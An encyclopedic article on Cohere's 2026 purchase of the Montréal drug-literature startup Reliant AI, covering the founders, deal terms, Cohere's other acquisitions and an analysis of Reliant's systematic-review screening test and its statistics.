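# Cohere's acquisition of Reliant AI

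## Cohere and Reliant AI before the purchase

On 19 May 2026 Cohere, an artificial intelligence company in Toronto, announced that it had bought Reliant AI, a startup of about 30 people in Montréal and Berlin. Reliant makes software that helps drug companies search and analyse scientific literature, and Cohere plans to build it into a version of its main product for the pharmaceutical industry.

Both companies work with large language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. A program that does this well enough can also write, summarise and answer questions. Training one from scratch is expensive, so a company that wants a model for one kind of job usually fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of that job. Reliant fine-tuned a large version of Llama 3.1, a model that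 Meta lets anyone download. *Improve Analyst Accuracy in Systematic Literature Reviews Using Reliant Tabular*, by Schlegel, Work and Bellemare, describes training it on 5,100 artificially produced examples designed to make its answers concise and reduce invented facts.

A language model on its own only returns text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. If an insurer refuses to pay a hospital's bill, for example, a language model alone could draft an appeal once somebody pasted in the relevant papers. An agent could also open the account and look up the insurer's rules itself, then send the draft to an employee for approval.

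Most people who use a language model send their text to the vendor's computers. Some companies can't or don't want to do that because their text contains patients' details or trade secrets. With private deployment, the customer instead runs the model on computers it controls, either in its own building or in a closed-off part of a commercial cloud. On its *Healthcare and Life Sciences* page, Cohere promises these customers that their data "never leaves" their systems.

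### Cohere

Former University of Toronto students Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019. The company trains its own language models. When the University of Toronto announced a partnership with Cohere, it called Cohere the only Canadian company developing "frontier" models, a word that usually means the most capable systems in the world. BetaKit's *Cohere acquires second company with German ties in Reliant AI* more usefully describes Cohere as betting on smaller models adapted for particular businesses instead of competing to build the largest general-purpose ones. This approach suits private deployment because smaller models need fewer computers, so more customers can afford to run them themselves.

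Cohere's main product is North, a platform for building and running agents that work with a company's own documents and systems. It combines several models that Cohere also sells separately. Embed finds passages in the company's files that are close in meaning to a request, and Rerank sorts them by relevance. A model from the Command series then writes the answer or decides on the next step. Decoder.ca's *Cohere Expands North AI Agent System to Wider Market* (2025) lists drafting reports, summarising requests and writing job postings as everyday uses.

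Cohere took 18 months to build North, according to Konrad (2025) in *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez On The Big AI Launch You Missed*. Gomez told Konrad that privacy was the most "under-appreciated bottleneck" holding businesses back from AI, and Cohere built North to address it. Cohere first sold customised versions to large organisations, including the Canadian bank RBC, the phone company Bell, the Saudi telecom company STC Group and the American firm Ensemble Health Partners, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Cohere opens up its North AI agent builder to businesses*. Cohere opened North to everyone else in August 2025.

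By the time it bought Reliant, Cohere had raised about US$1.6 billion. Its investors included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the software companies Oracle and Salesforce, several Canadian pension funds and the Montréal venture capital firm Inovia Capital. It employed more than 550 people, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Cohere buys Montreal's Reliant AI in pharma market push*. A month before the purchase, it had announced a plan to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. It was also facing more competition from OpenAI and Anthropic, which, according to Hemmadi, were launching tools for fields such as law and finance and buying startups that already served those fields.

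### Cohere's earlier work in healthcare

Cohere wrote in its announcement that the purchase built on its "existing partnerships across administrative, clinical, and revenue cycle workflows", but it did not name any of them. "Revenue cycle" is an American hospital term for the billing process, from getting an insurer's approval for a treatment to collecting the final payment.

The wording suggests Ensemble, a company in Cincinnati that runs billing for hospitals. When Cohere (2025) announced its partnership with Ensemble that June, it promised a system for "healthcare providers, clinical teams, and revenue cycle teams", which is nearly the same list, and described the project as the first use of North in healthcare. In the health and life sciences category of Cohere's blog, Ensemble is the only partner named in a headline before Reliant. Cohere may have had other healthcare partners, since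 its healthcare page also quotes the head of BlueDot, a company that tracks outbreaks of infectious disease, on the prospect of working together. But Ensemble is the only one whose work with Cohere the companies have described in any detail.

Almost all of that work is about getting hospitals paid. Ensemble managed billing for 28 American health systems, with about $40 billion a year in patient revenue between them (Ensemble, 2025). The first agents it developed with Cohere handle insurance reimbursement. They interpret the state of an account and take several steps to resolve it, under human supervision. On launch day, Ensemble forecast that they would handle at least 40% of the follow-up tasks on unpaid accounts that had previously needed a person. The same release also includes results that appear to be measured, such as appeals against refused claims moving 40% faster, but Ensemble credits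 those to its whole collection of AI tools, so they are little evidence of how well North works.

In March 2026 the two companies announced that they were building a language model specifically for hospital billing. Ensemble (2026) argued that most AI products for billing take a general-purpose model and put the rules of the trade into the prompt for each use. Long prompts cost more to process and strain the model's reasoning, and in Ensemble's view accuracy eventually stops improving. Fine-tuning on real billing tasks is supposed to put that knowledge into the model itself. Cohere makes much the same case for buying Reliant. Ensemble said that the training would use no identifiable patient data, and would draw on its staff's expertise, its written procedures, patterns in insurers' behaviour and synthetic data made from de-identified records. The model was still being built and the announcement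 included no test results, so the argument for fine-tuning remained untested.

This work is only loosely clinical. Cohere's agents read medical language because insurers' rules depend on it, and one of their jobs is utilisation management, or checking whether a treatment meets the conditions for payment. Nobody at Ensemble was using North to develop a drug or review the evidence for one. Cohere needed new expertise for that, which Reliant had.

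### Reliant AI

Karl Moritz Hermann, Marc Bellemare and Richard Schlegel founded Reliant in June 2023. Its main product, Reliant Tabular, automates much of a systematic literature review, in which analysts find, select and summarise all the studies on a question using a method they set in advance. Analysts also use it to survey the drugs competitors are developing.

Reliant's software mainly goes through published studies, reports of past trials and regulatory documents, not patients' records. *Reliant AI raises US$11.3M seed round for pharma analytics tools* (Hemmadi, 2024) described the raw material as "public scientific and clinical data", where "clinical" refers to drug trials. News coverage of the purchase can obscure this. BetaKit wrote that the deal would push Cohere's product into "a new vertical: healthcare", and Gomez's own statement was mostly about healthcare too. Healthcare wasn't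 new to Cohere either, as its work with Ensemble shows. Ensemble's agents handle patients' accounts, so they have to run in an environment that complies with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information. Published trial reports contain no such private information. A drug company is more likely to want to protect the question it is asking, since a rival could learn a lot from knowing which diseases its analysts are reading about.

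Reliant's early customers were often trying to answer business questions, such as whether a drug would find a market or how a trial was likely to turn out, although Hermann said that the merged companies would "accelerate drug discovery". In Reliant's launch announcement, carried in insideHPC's *GenAI Analytics Provider, Reliant AI, Launches Out of Stealth* (2024), the strategy director of OMass Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, praised the software for early commercial assessments. Inovia Capital, which invested in both Reliant and Cohere, called the market "commercial pharma".

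Hermann, Reliant's chief executive, worked as a consultant at McKinsey, took a doctorate at Oxford in computational linguistics and machine learning, and then started Dark Blue Labs with Edward Grefenstette, Phil Blunsom and Nando de Freitas. The University of Oxford described the company's aim as making human languages understandable to computers. Google bought Dark Blue Labs in 2014, and all four founders joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Cohere later hired two of them, and in *Announcing Cohere London* Gomez introduced Blunsom as chief scientist and Grefenstette as head of machine learning. Hermann stayed at DeepMind for five years and then ran Saiga, a startup for automating personal paperwork, before Reliant.

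One of Hermann's DeepMind papers addressed a problem that recurs in Reliant's business. In 2015, researchers who wanted a program to read a document and answer questions about it had at most hundreds of worked examples to train on. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) made about a million from news articles. CNN and the Daily Mail publish short bullet-point summaries with their articles. The team removed one name from a bullet point and trained the program to work out the missing name from the article.

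A program can complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" with "cancer" without opening the article, because the words "prostate" and "cancer" so often go together. So the researchers replaced the names in each article and question with arbitrary codes, and reshuffled the codes every time the program saw the example, so that the answer had to come from the document rather than from general knowledge. The programs that did best used attention, then a fairly new technique, which lets a network give more weight to the parts of a document that bear on the question. A drug company's analyst has the same worry about language models today. If a model fills in the number of patients in a trial, the analyst needs to know that the number came from the report of that trial and isn't just a plausible guess.

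Bellemare, Reliant's chief scientific officer, is a specialist in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers or actions and adjusting it towards higher scores. He was an early member of DeepMind's research group and led the reinforcement-learning team at Google Brain in Montréal from 2017 to 2023, according to Inovia Capital's *Marc Bellemare, PhD biography*. He holds a research chair at Mila, Montréal's AI institute. He worked on the Arcade Learning Environment, which tests learning programs on old Atari video games and became a standard tool in the field.

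He also developed distributional reinforcement learning. The usual method estimates the average score an action will lead to, while the distributional method estimates how likely each possible score is. For example, an action that always earns 5 points has the same average as one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, so a program that tracks only averages can't distinguish between them. Bellemare has also applied reinforcement learning outside games, most visibly to steering the stratospheric balloons of Loon, a Google project to provide internet access from the air.

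Schlegel ran Reliant's commercial side and knew its customers. According to Inovia Capital's *Richard Schlegel, PhD biography*, he completed a doctorate on lung cancer at Imperial College London, then worked as a consultant advising biotechnology, drug and medical-device companies on commercial strategy. Before Reliant, he set up the German life-sciences office of the consultancy Guidehouse in Berlin and spent two years at EY-Parthenon, Ernst & Young's strategy arm.

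Reliant kept quiet about its work until August 2024, when it announced US$11.3 million in seed funding, led jointly by Inovia and the Seattle firm Tola Capital. Reports of the purchase often give a figure of US$13.5 million instead, and BetaKit wrote in 2026 that Reliant had "launched" with that amount. BetaKit's 2024 article *Ex-Google DeepMind leaders bring Reliant AI out of stealth* explained that US$13.5 million was the total Reliant had raised so far, including a round in the autumn of 2023 whose investors included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Reliant had therefore raised about US$2.2 million before the seed round. Hemmadi's 2026 article gives the same total from the database PitchBook, so Reliant seems to have raised no further venture capital in the 21 months before the sale, though it grew from 20 employees to just over 30.

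Inovia generally prefers startups that build their products on other companies' models, since customising a model takes more money and carries different risks. It said it made an exception for Reliant because of the founders' record and because it thought off-the-shelf models weren't accurate enough for drug companies. Steve Woods, the Inovia partner who praised Reliant's prospects in 2024, has led financings for both Reliant and Cohere. He therefore had an interest on both sides of the sale when he told Hemmadi there was "real alignment" between the two companies.

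## What Cohere bought

Cohere called the deal an acquisition, in which one company takes control of another, usually by buying its owners' shares. In a merger, two companies combine into one and the owners of both keep a stake in it. An acqui-hire is an acquisition made mainly to get the staff, so the buyer often closes the product and drops the customers.

Cohere absorbed Reliant rather than merging with it. Reliant's staff joined a company nearly 20 times as large, Cohere kept its name and chief executive, and Reliant's chief executive became a vice-president at Cohere. It is less clear whether the deal was an acqui-hire, because Cohere took over Reliant's product, data and customers as well as its staff, and disclosed almost nothing about what any of them was worth.

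### The team

A Cohere spokesperson told Deschamps (2026) of The Canadian Press that Reliant's whole staff would move to Cohere. Deschamps put the number at about 30, Hemmadi wrote "30-plus" and BetaKit wrote "more than 30", all of which are consistent with a staff of 31 or 32. Deschamps listed offices in Montréal, Berlin and Denver. Cohere mentioned only Montréal and Berlin, and BetaKit wrote that the staff were divided between those two cities, so if Reliant still had a Denver office, it was probably very small.

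Hermann became vice-president of "AI verticalizations" in Berlin. The companies use "verticalization" to mean adapting a general product to the tasks, data and rules of one industry. According to Hemmadi, Hermann would lead this work across the industries Cohere wanted to enter, and Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said there could be as many as 20. Bellemare became vice-president of modeling in Montréal. Baker McKenzie, the law firm that advised Cohere on the purchase, wrote that Schlegel would join as well, but neither the firm nor Cohere named a post for him. His job may have been too junior to announce, but he was the founder who knew drug companies best as customers, and the two posts Cohere did announce aren't specific to drugs.

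Reliant's locations in Montréal and Germany were also useful to Cohere. When Cohere opened its Montréal office, it had only seven employees in Quebec out of more than 400 worldwide, according to Mila, Bellemare's research institute. Pineau runs that office, and Reliant's Montréal staff were to join it. Cohere may have had an even smaller presence in Germany. It wrote in its announcement that the purchase built on its "established presence in Canada and Germany", but the offices it listed there were Toronto, San Francisco, London, New York, Montréal, Paris and Seoul, none of which is in Germany.

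### The software and the data

Cohere also acquired Reliant Tabular and the technology behind it. Cohere said the software could review literature, survey competing drugs, extract facts from regulatory documents, find precedents for a treatment and model whether a drug was likely to find a market. Cohere planned to build these abilities into North for Pharma, a version of its agent platform for drug company staff in research, clinical development and scientific analysis.

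Reliant's training examples and methods were probably worth more to Cohere than the language model inside Reliant's software. Reliant had built that model from Meta's Llama. Cohere has its own Command models, which its engineers could train using the same examples and methods. Many of Cohere's customers run its models on their own hardware. Woods, the Inovia partner, similarly told Hemmadi that North would appeal more to these customers once Reliant's researchers could improve an already trained model with specialised data.

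Much therefore depends on the data. Cohere said it was getting "proprietary biomedical datasets", but didn't explain what was in them, how large they were or where they came from. The phrase could cover datasets of very different value. Reliant might, for example, have had a large collection of published papers and trial reports, cleaned up and indexed. A competitor could assemble much of that from public sources, and publishers own the copyright in many of the papers.

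The datasets might instead consist of examples for training and testing a model, such as questions about a study with answers checked by an expert. These are slow and expensive to produce, and Cohere could reuse them each time it trained a new model. Hemmadi wrote that Reliant had developed specialised data to help models give users the right answers, which suggests that at least some of the datasets were like this. The datasets probably didn't include drug companies' own files, because a supplier that processes a customer's documents doesn't normally own them and so can't sell them.

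### The customers

Cohere took over Reliant's customer relationships and named three of the customers: the British drug company GSK, the Japanese company Kyowa Kirin and Medicus Pharma. Hemmadi, BetaKit and Deschamps also named GSK and Kyowa Kirin, but none of them listed Medicus third. Hemmadi and BetaKit listed the French company Ipsen, and Deschamps listed OMass Therapeutics, the biotechnology company quoted in Reliant's launch announcement.

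These lists don't contradict each other, since none was presented as complete. Together they give five names. It is a little surprising that Cohere named Medicus rather than Ipsen, a much larger and better-known company. One possible reason is that suppliers often need a customer's consent before using its name in publicity, and Medicus had already publicised its dealings with Reliant.

On the public record, Medicus Pharma was only a prospective customer of Reliant. In December 2025 it announced a non-binding letter of intent with Reliant for a one-year project costing at most $200,000, with payments tied to milestones. Medicus warned that the two companies might never sign a definitive agreement, and that they had yet to settle who would own the resulting intellectual property. Listed companies routinely include such warnings, so the project may well have gone ahead, but if the two signed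 a contract in the five months before the sale, Cohere didn't mention it.

The work would also have been unusual for Reliant, which mostly sold tools for reading published studies. Medicus was preparing a trial of Teverelix, a hormone-blocking drug for advanced prostate cancer and for men who suddenly become unable to urinate. It wanted software to help choose the hospitals that would run the trial, forecast how quickly each would enrol patients, and work out which patients to include. This meant combining public and commercial data with Medicus's clinical records. The project is therefore a poor guide to what GSK or Kyowa Kirin were paying for.

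The Medicus engagement is the only one of Reliant's with a public price. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, put Cohere's 2025 revenue at $240 million. Even if Medicus paid the full $200,000, that would add less than 0.1% to Cohere's revenue. GSK's contract could easily be many times larger, but unless Reliant's other customers were paying on a completely different scale, Cohere can't have bought the company for its existing sales. The relationships were probably worth more as introductions. A drug company that already uses Reliant's software has approved the supplier, trained some of its analysts and found out where the software makes mistakes. Cohere would have to wait for a new customer to do all of this.

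### Price and structure

Deschamps reported that Cohere refused to say how much it was paying or how it had structured the purchase. Neither company published Reliant's revenue, profits or losses, or number of customers. The only contract figure either company published was the ceiling in the Medicus letter. They also didn't say whether the founders had to stay at Cohere for some period to receive their full payment, a common condition when a buyer especially wants to keep people.

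A buyer usually acquires a company in one of two ways. It can purchase the shares, in which case the company continues to exist under a new owner, with all its contracts and debts. Or it can purchase selected assets, such as the software and customer contracts, and leave the rest behind. Cohere wrote that it would "assume" Reliant's customer relationships, which sounds more like a purchase of assets, but press-release writers don't choose their verbs with this distinction in mind. Baker McKenzie's notice is no clearer. It lists the 16 lawyers who worked on the deal, all but one of them in Germany, including specialists in employment, intellectual property, real estate and data privacy. This suggests that much of the legal work concerned Reliant's German business.

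It would also help to know whether Cohere paid in cash or in its own shares. Investors valued Cohere at US$7 billion in September 2025. By 29 October 2026 it was seeking to raise money at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (roughly US$26 billion), according to the research firm Sacra. Part of that increase would come from the new money and the planned merger with Aleph Alpha. Even so, if Reliant's owners took shares at close to the 2025 price rather than cash, their payment could now be worth considerably more than it was on the day of the sale.

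The only public hint about the price comes from Woods, who told Hemmadi that Reliant had been doing well on its own and that the sale would bring Inovia a good return in a short time. Inovia had co-led Reliant's main funding round, so Woods was in a position to know. But investors had put a total of US$13.5 million into Reliant, so Inovia could have made a good return even if the price was tiny by the standards of AI companies.

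Reliant's finances may have been weaker than "doing well" suggests. It had apparently gone 21 months without new venture capital. If it had 25 employees on average over that time, and each cost US$200,000 a year including computing and office space, which is only a guess, it would have spent about US$9 million. It had also spent some of the US$13.5 million before August 2024. Unless customers were covering a fair part of the costs, Reliant would soon have needed another funding round or a buyer. That is normal for a startup of its age and doesn't mean that Woods was wrong, but outsiders can't check whether the company was doing well.

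Inovia's investment in Cohere weakens the claim further. When a startup is sold to an unrelated buyer, the price is evidence of its value, because the buyer has reason to pay as little as possible. Here, one of the seller's main investors also owned part of the buyer. If Inovia held, for example, 20% of Reliant and 2% of Cohere (the real percentages aren't public), it would still have wanted a high price, since every additional million dollars Cohere paid would bring it $200,000 and cost it about $20,000. But it could accept a lower price more easily than an investor with no stake in Cohere, especially if it thought the purchase would make Cohere more valuable.

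There is no sign that Inovia acted improperly. Venture capital firms often introduce their portfolio companies to each other, and Cohere had many other shareholders who would have objected to overpaying. Inovia also put more money into Cohere in the October round. But Woods had reasons to describe the deal as a success for both sides, whatever the price was. Inovia raises money from investors who want to hear about profitable sales, and it would hardly want to suggest that one of its companies had overpaid for another or rescued it. His statement is good evidence mainly that Inovia didn't lose money on Reliant.

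### Whether Cohere was buying the staff

Much of what is known fits an acqui-hire. Reliant was small and probably had small sales. Cohere gave two of the founders jobs that extend well beyond the drug industry. Pineau told Hemmadi that the team's experience in building both models and products made Reliant attractive. Woods praised the team's skill in reinforcement learning and in improving how agents carry out tasks. Neither claimed that Reliant's software was better than its competitors'.

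Hemmadi noted that many technology companies were using acqui-hires to bring in top researchers and engineers. Pineau said this wasn't Cohere's strategy. "We're not really interested in just sweeping up anything that's on the market," she said. She explained that Cohere looked only for teams that were a good fit, based on where they were and what they were working on.

Pineau rejected only the idea that Cohere would buy any group of talented people that became available. She didn't say that it had bought Reliant for something other than its people, and her own test for a purchase was whether the team fitted. Her comments are therefore consistent with a carefully chosen acqui-hire. Her remark about location also suggests that Cohere was at least partly interested in the employees, since software can be used from anywhere, and Cohere had employed few people in Quebec and listed no German office.

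Cohere's commitments after the deal are the best evidence that it wanted more than Reliant's researchers. It took on Reliant's customers, said it would continue the company's work with large drug companies, and announced a product, North for Pharma, that would use Reliant's technology. A buyer that wanted only the researchers could have avoided these commitments, which cost money and take up the new hires' time. The team's knowledge of the drug industry also matters more for North for Pharma than it would for general research at Cohere.

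On balance, Cohere bought a whole business, and the staff were probably its most valuable part. Facts that the companies kept private could change this judgment. The case for calling the deal an acqui-hire would be much stronger if most of the price depended on the founders staying for several years, and weaker if the datasets held many thousands of expert-checked examples or GSK was paying millions a year. What happened to Reliant's product after the sale, covered in the discussion of North for Pharma, also matters, because a buyer that wants only the staff has little reason to maintain the software.

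### Cohere's other deals in 2026

When Cohere bought Reliant, it did not own Aleph Alpha. The two companies had announced only a plan to combine, and Deschamps noted that Aleph Alpha's shareholders still had to approve it. BetaKit wrote in its 19 May headline that Cohere had acquired a "second company with German ties", and began the article by saying that it had acquired "yet another" one. Readers could easily conclude from this that Cohere already owned Aleph Alpha, although BetaKit correctly referred to a "planned takeover" further down.

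The companies signed a binding agreement almost four months later, on 16 September. Cohere said then that the deal still needed final regulatory approvals. BetaKit reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) that the deal should close before the end of the year.

The Aleph Alpha deal had probably not closed by 13 November, although Cohere wrote that day that it had "completed four strategic M&A transactions this year" and counted Aleph Alpha among them. BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026), published the same day, described the deal as in its final stages. It also put Cohere's workforce at more than 800, whereas Cohere had said in September that the deal would take it above 1,000. Cohere seems to have counted the signed agreement as a completed transaction. There appears to have been no announcement of the closing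 by early December.

Both companies describe the Aleph Alpha deal as a merger, and it is one in that the owners of both will hold shares in the combined company. But Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*, which also gave the companies' most recent valuations as roughly $7 billion for Cohere and $3 billion for Aleph Alpha. If those valuations had still held, Aleph Alpha's owners could have expected 30%. The combined company will use Cohere's name and keep Gomez as chief executive. In April, BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* cited an unnamed source who said Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha, and the share split supports that.

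The Next Web argued that calling the Aleph Alpha deal a merger was useful to the Canadian and German governments. Ministers from both countries attended the announcement in Berlin. The German side also got some of what a merger would have given it. In April the plan was for a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany, but by September the companies were promising equal headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. When the deal closes, Aleph Alpha's Ilhan Scheer is to become chief operating officer and Samuel Weinbach chief research officer. No one from Reliant received a position that senior.

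Aleph Alpha develops small language models for businesses and government agencies, builds custom tests for them, and helps customers deploy them. Cohere already did much of the same work. The merger would give it more of the same business in a new country, along with German government relationships and €500 million that the Schwarz Group, a German retailer and Aleph Alpha shareholder, planned to invest. Reliant brought much less money and far fewer people, but it gave Cohere a specialism it lacked.

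Aisle, a Czech cybersecurity company with 50 employees, is a closer comparison. Its systems search software for security flaws and repair them with little human involvement. Cohere announced the purchase on 16 October and completed it by 13 November. As with Reliant, the founders took posts at Cohere, and an existing office became the base for a new line of business. Ondrej Vlcek leads a new division, Cohere Cyber, Jaya Baloo is responsible for security across the company, and Stanislav Fort helps train AI models and works on their security. Cohere plans to expand Aisle's Prague office into its global centre for this work.

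The fourth deal, for the London startup Cubic, looks the most like an acqui-hire. Cubic makes software that uses AI to review code, and Cohere apparently said nothing publicly about the purchase until it was complete. Cohere wrote that it was "welcoming the team behind cubic", and BetaKit reported that the team and its technology would help Cohere's own engineers find security flaws, improve their code and work faster. Cohere didn't disclose what it paid for Cubic or Aisle either.

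These purchases explain only a small part of Cohere's growth in staff. Its workforce grew from more than 550 in May, before Reliant's employees joined, to more than 800 in November, apparently before Aisle's did. About 30 of the roughly 250 additional people came from Reliant. Cohere could evidently hire most of the people it wanted without buying their employers, which gives some support to Pineau's claim that it chose its acquisitions for more than the number of engineers they would bring.

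## Reliant's literature-review software and its own tests

Reliant built Tabular largely for systematic literature reviews, in which analysts set the method in advance. Cohere took over the product along with Reliant's staff.

An ordinary literature review depends much more on its author's judgment than a systematic review does. An expert on migraine who wants to summarise the evidence for a new drug will probably start with the trials she already knows, search for a few more and stop when she thinks she has enough. Her summary may be excellent, but readers can't tell what she left out, and if she likes the drug she may remember the favourable trials better. In a systematic review, she would write down beforehand where she would search and which studies would count, then apply those rules to everything she found. Another team with the same plan should end up with nearly the same studies.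 Many reviewers follow detailed rules from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical treatments. Clarivate's *AI and systematic literature reviews* presents such rules as a way to counter researchers' biases.

### The steps of a review

Reliant presented both of its published tests at conferences of ISPOR, a professional society for people who study the costs and effects of medical treatments. ISPOR's *Generative AI for Systematic Literature Reviews* divides a review into seven tasks, from planning the search to writing the report.

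Before any of these tasks, the reviewers need a question narrow enough to decide which studies to include. They usually specify the patients, the treatment, what it is compared with, the outcome and the type of study. For the migraine drug, they might ask whether it reduces headache days per month in adults with chronic migraine, compared with a placebo, in randomised trials.

Reviewers then turn the question into search terms for databases such as PubMed, the American government's free index of biomedical papers. The drug may appear under its brand name in one trial report and its development code in another, so the search has to include every name. Reviewers search broadly to avoid missing relevant studies, so most of what they find is irrelevant.

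The next step is screening, in which reviewers decide which studies to keep. They first read only titles and abstracts, the short summaries at the top of papers, and then read the full text of the studies that remain. Cochrane's handbook recommends that at least two people screen every paper independently. This doubles the money and staff needed, according to *Automated Paper Screening for Clinical Reviews Using Large Language Models*. Someone screening alone can miss as many as 13% of the relevant studies, while a pair misses about 3%.

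In data extraction, reviewers copy facts from each remaining study into a table, usually with one row per study and one column per fact, such as the number of patients or the change in headache days. They also judge how far to trust each study, for example by checking whether patients knew which treatment they were getting.

The last step is synthesis, or drawing a conclusion from all the studies together. Reviewers do this in words or by meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives larger trials more weight. Earlier mistakes can badly distort the conclusion. For example, if someone types 1,200 patients instead of 120, that trial may count for about ten times as much as it should.

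The whole process can take more than 1,000 hours. Cassell, of the drug company Merck, notes that a review can come out long after it was started. New trials keep appearing in the meantime, so the review may already be out of date when it is published.

Drug companies pay for this work largely because permission to sell a drug doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy it. In many countries, a public body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises on whether the health service should pay for a drug. It wants to know how the new drug compares with the treatments patients already take, and often no trial has compared them directly. The company can find every trial that tested either treatment against a placebo and use the results to estimate the difference. Leaving out one unfavourable trial could change the estimate, and the public body's own experts may notice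 the omission, so the company has a strong reason to want a complete review.

### What Tabular does

Tabular mainly handles the middle steps of this process, and the analyst still chooses the question. For the search, Reliant offered its own index of more than 38 million publications, conference abstracts and trial records, according to WaytoAGI, an AI directory that appears to repeat Reliant's description. PubMed is about the same size, so much of the index may have come from there.

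Tabular screens documents by comparing each one with the analyst's criteria, and the analyst can check its decisions. Reliant AI advertised on its website that the software could handle abstracts, full papers and conference material. Conference material matters in the drug industry because companies often present trial results at a meeting months before a journal publishes them.

Tabular then extracts the requested facts. Analysts can upload any number of documents, trace each finding to its source, and highlight the passage in the original PDF. According to Hemmadi, Reliant supplemented its version of Llama with its own models, which help determine whether answers are accurate. The link to the source is probably the more important safeguard, since an analyst can use it without trusting any model.

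Tabular helps less with synthesis. In its launch announcement, carried by insideHPC, Reliant promised answers in a "report-ready format", which suggests finished tables rather than an argument. Neither the announcement nor the website mentions meta-analysis or assessing a study's reliability, so analysts presumably did these themselves or with other software.

The same functions work for an asset scan, a survey of the drugs that companies are developing for a disease. Each row of the table is a drug instead of a study, and the columns might give its owner, how it works and how far its trials have got. An asset scan needn't meet the formal standards of a systematic review, but missing a competitor's drug can still lead to an expensive mistake.

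### The screening test

Reliant presented its test of screening at ISPOR's conference in Montréal in May 2025. All three authors worked for Reliant, and two, Schlegel and Bellemare, were founders. They repeated part of a review that another team had already used to test GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Using that team's search terms, they collected 982 abstracts from PubMed, of which 50 were relevant.

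Reliant tested an agent built around its fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The agent took a document and a description of what the reviewer was looking for. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and gives it to the model before the model answers. The agent then scored the document's relevance using a series of prompts and an algorithm that Reliant kept secret.

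The agent kept 89 abstracts for further review, including all 50 relevant ones. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Not relevant | 39 | 893 | 932 |
| Total | 89 | 893 | 982 |

The agent's recall, the share of relevant studies that it kept, was 100% (50 out of 50). A screener that kept all 982 abstracts would also score 100%, so recall needs to be read alongside precision, the share of kept studies that are relevant. Schlegel and colleagues didn't give the agent's precision, but it works out at 56% (50 out of 89), compared with 5% for keeping everything.

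Including some irrelevant abstracts to avoid missing relevant ones is a good trade-off for a reviewer. A reviewer using the agent would have had to read 89 abstracts instead of 982, about 91% fewer, and could have discarded the 39 irrelevant ones fairly quickly. If the agent had missed relevant abstracts, the reviewer would have had to recheck all the rejected ones to find them. Schlegel and colleagues give the same reason for prioritizing recall.

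Schlegel and colleagues also reported a false-positive rate of 9.1%, which can't be right. The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant studies that a screener wrongly keeps. The agent kept 89 of the 982 abstracts, and 50 of those were relevant, so it wrongly kept 39 of the 932 irrelevant ones, or 4.2%. The 9.1% figure matches the share of all abstracts that the agent kept, so they probably used the wrong formula.

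The mistake made Reliant's software look worse than it was, so it doesn't suggest that Reliant was exaggerating. But Reliant also described the false-positive rates of its agent and GPT-4 as "comparable", and that comparison is meaningless if Reliant calculated only one of the rates correctly.

#### The comparison with an analyst

A junior analyst doing the same task found 46 of the 50 relevant abstracts (92% recall), four fewer than the agent. If the agent and the analyst were equally good, and each of those four misses was equally likely to be made by either, one of them would still make all four one time in eight, so the test can't rule out luck.

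The agent's perfect score is also imprecise, because the test had only 50 relevant abstracts to find. The 95% confidence interval for 50 out of 50 runs from about 93% to 100%. An agent that finds 93% of relevant abstracts in the long run would still have about a 1-in-40 chance of finding all 50.

The analyst missed 8% of the relevant studies, which is better than the 13% that a lone reviewer can miss. But a review done to Cochrane's standard would have had at least two screeners, so Reliant's agent did better than one person, not better than the normal human process. A more useful test would have replaced one of two reviewers with the agent and counted the relevant studies the pair missed. That would have been closer to how customers would use Tabular, since Reliant was selling it to analysts who would check its work.

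Schlegel and colleagues don't say who decided that 50 abstracts were relevant. If it was the team that did the original review, the agent's 100% means that it found everything that team had found. If the agent kept a study the team had wrongly rejected, the test would count it as a false positive. Some of the agent's 39 false positives could therefore be correct, but someone would have to reread them to find out.

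#### The comparison with GPT-4

Schlegel and colleagues gave GPT-4's recall as 87%, citing "Kerr et al." without a full reference. They probably meant *Concordance between generative artificial intelligence (genAI) and human reviewers*, by Kerr, Norman and colleagues. Concordance means agreement, so 87% is probably the share of the studies chosen by human reviewers that GPT-4 also chose.

That figure can't come from a single pass over Reliant's 50 relevant abstracts, because finding 43 would give 86% and finding 44 would give 88%. It could be an average of several runs, since a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice. It could also come from a different set of abstracts, in which GPT-4 found, say, 20 of 23. PubMed grows every day, so when Reliant repeated an old search, it may well have found papers added since the first one. In that case the two systems were tested on different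 abstracts, which may account for some of the 13-point gap between them.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of abstracts. *Optimising Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in Systematic Literature Review (SLR)* (Miles, Giles and colleagues, 2024), which Kerr and Norman also worked on, tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on a review of inhaled treatments for a lung disease. The model's recall was 35%. It usually recognised the right patients and outcomes but struggled with the more complicated question of which treatments each study compared. Reliant tested its agent on only one review, so its 100% result is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a question like that.

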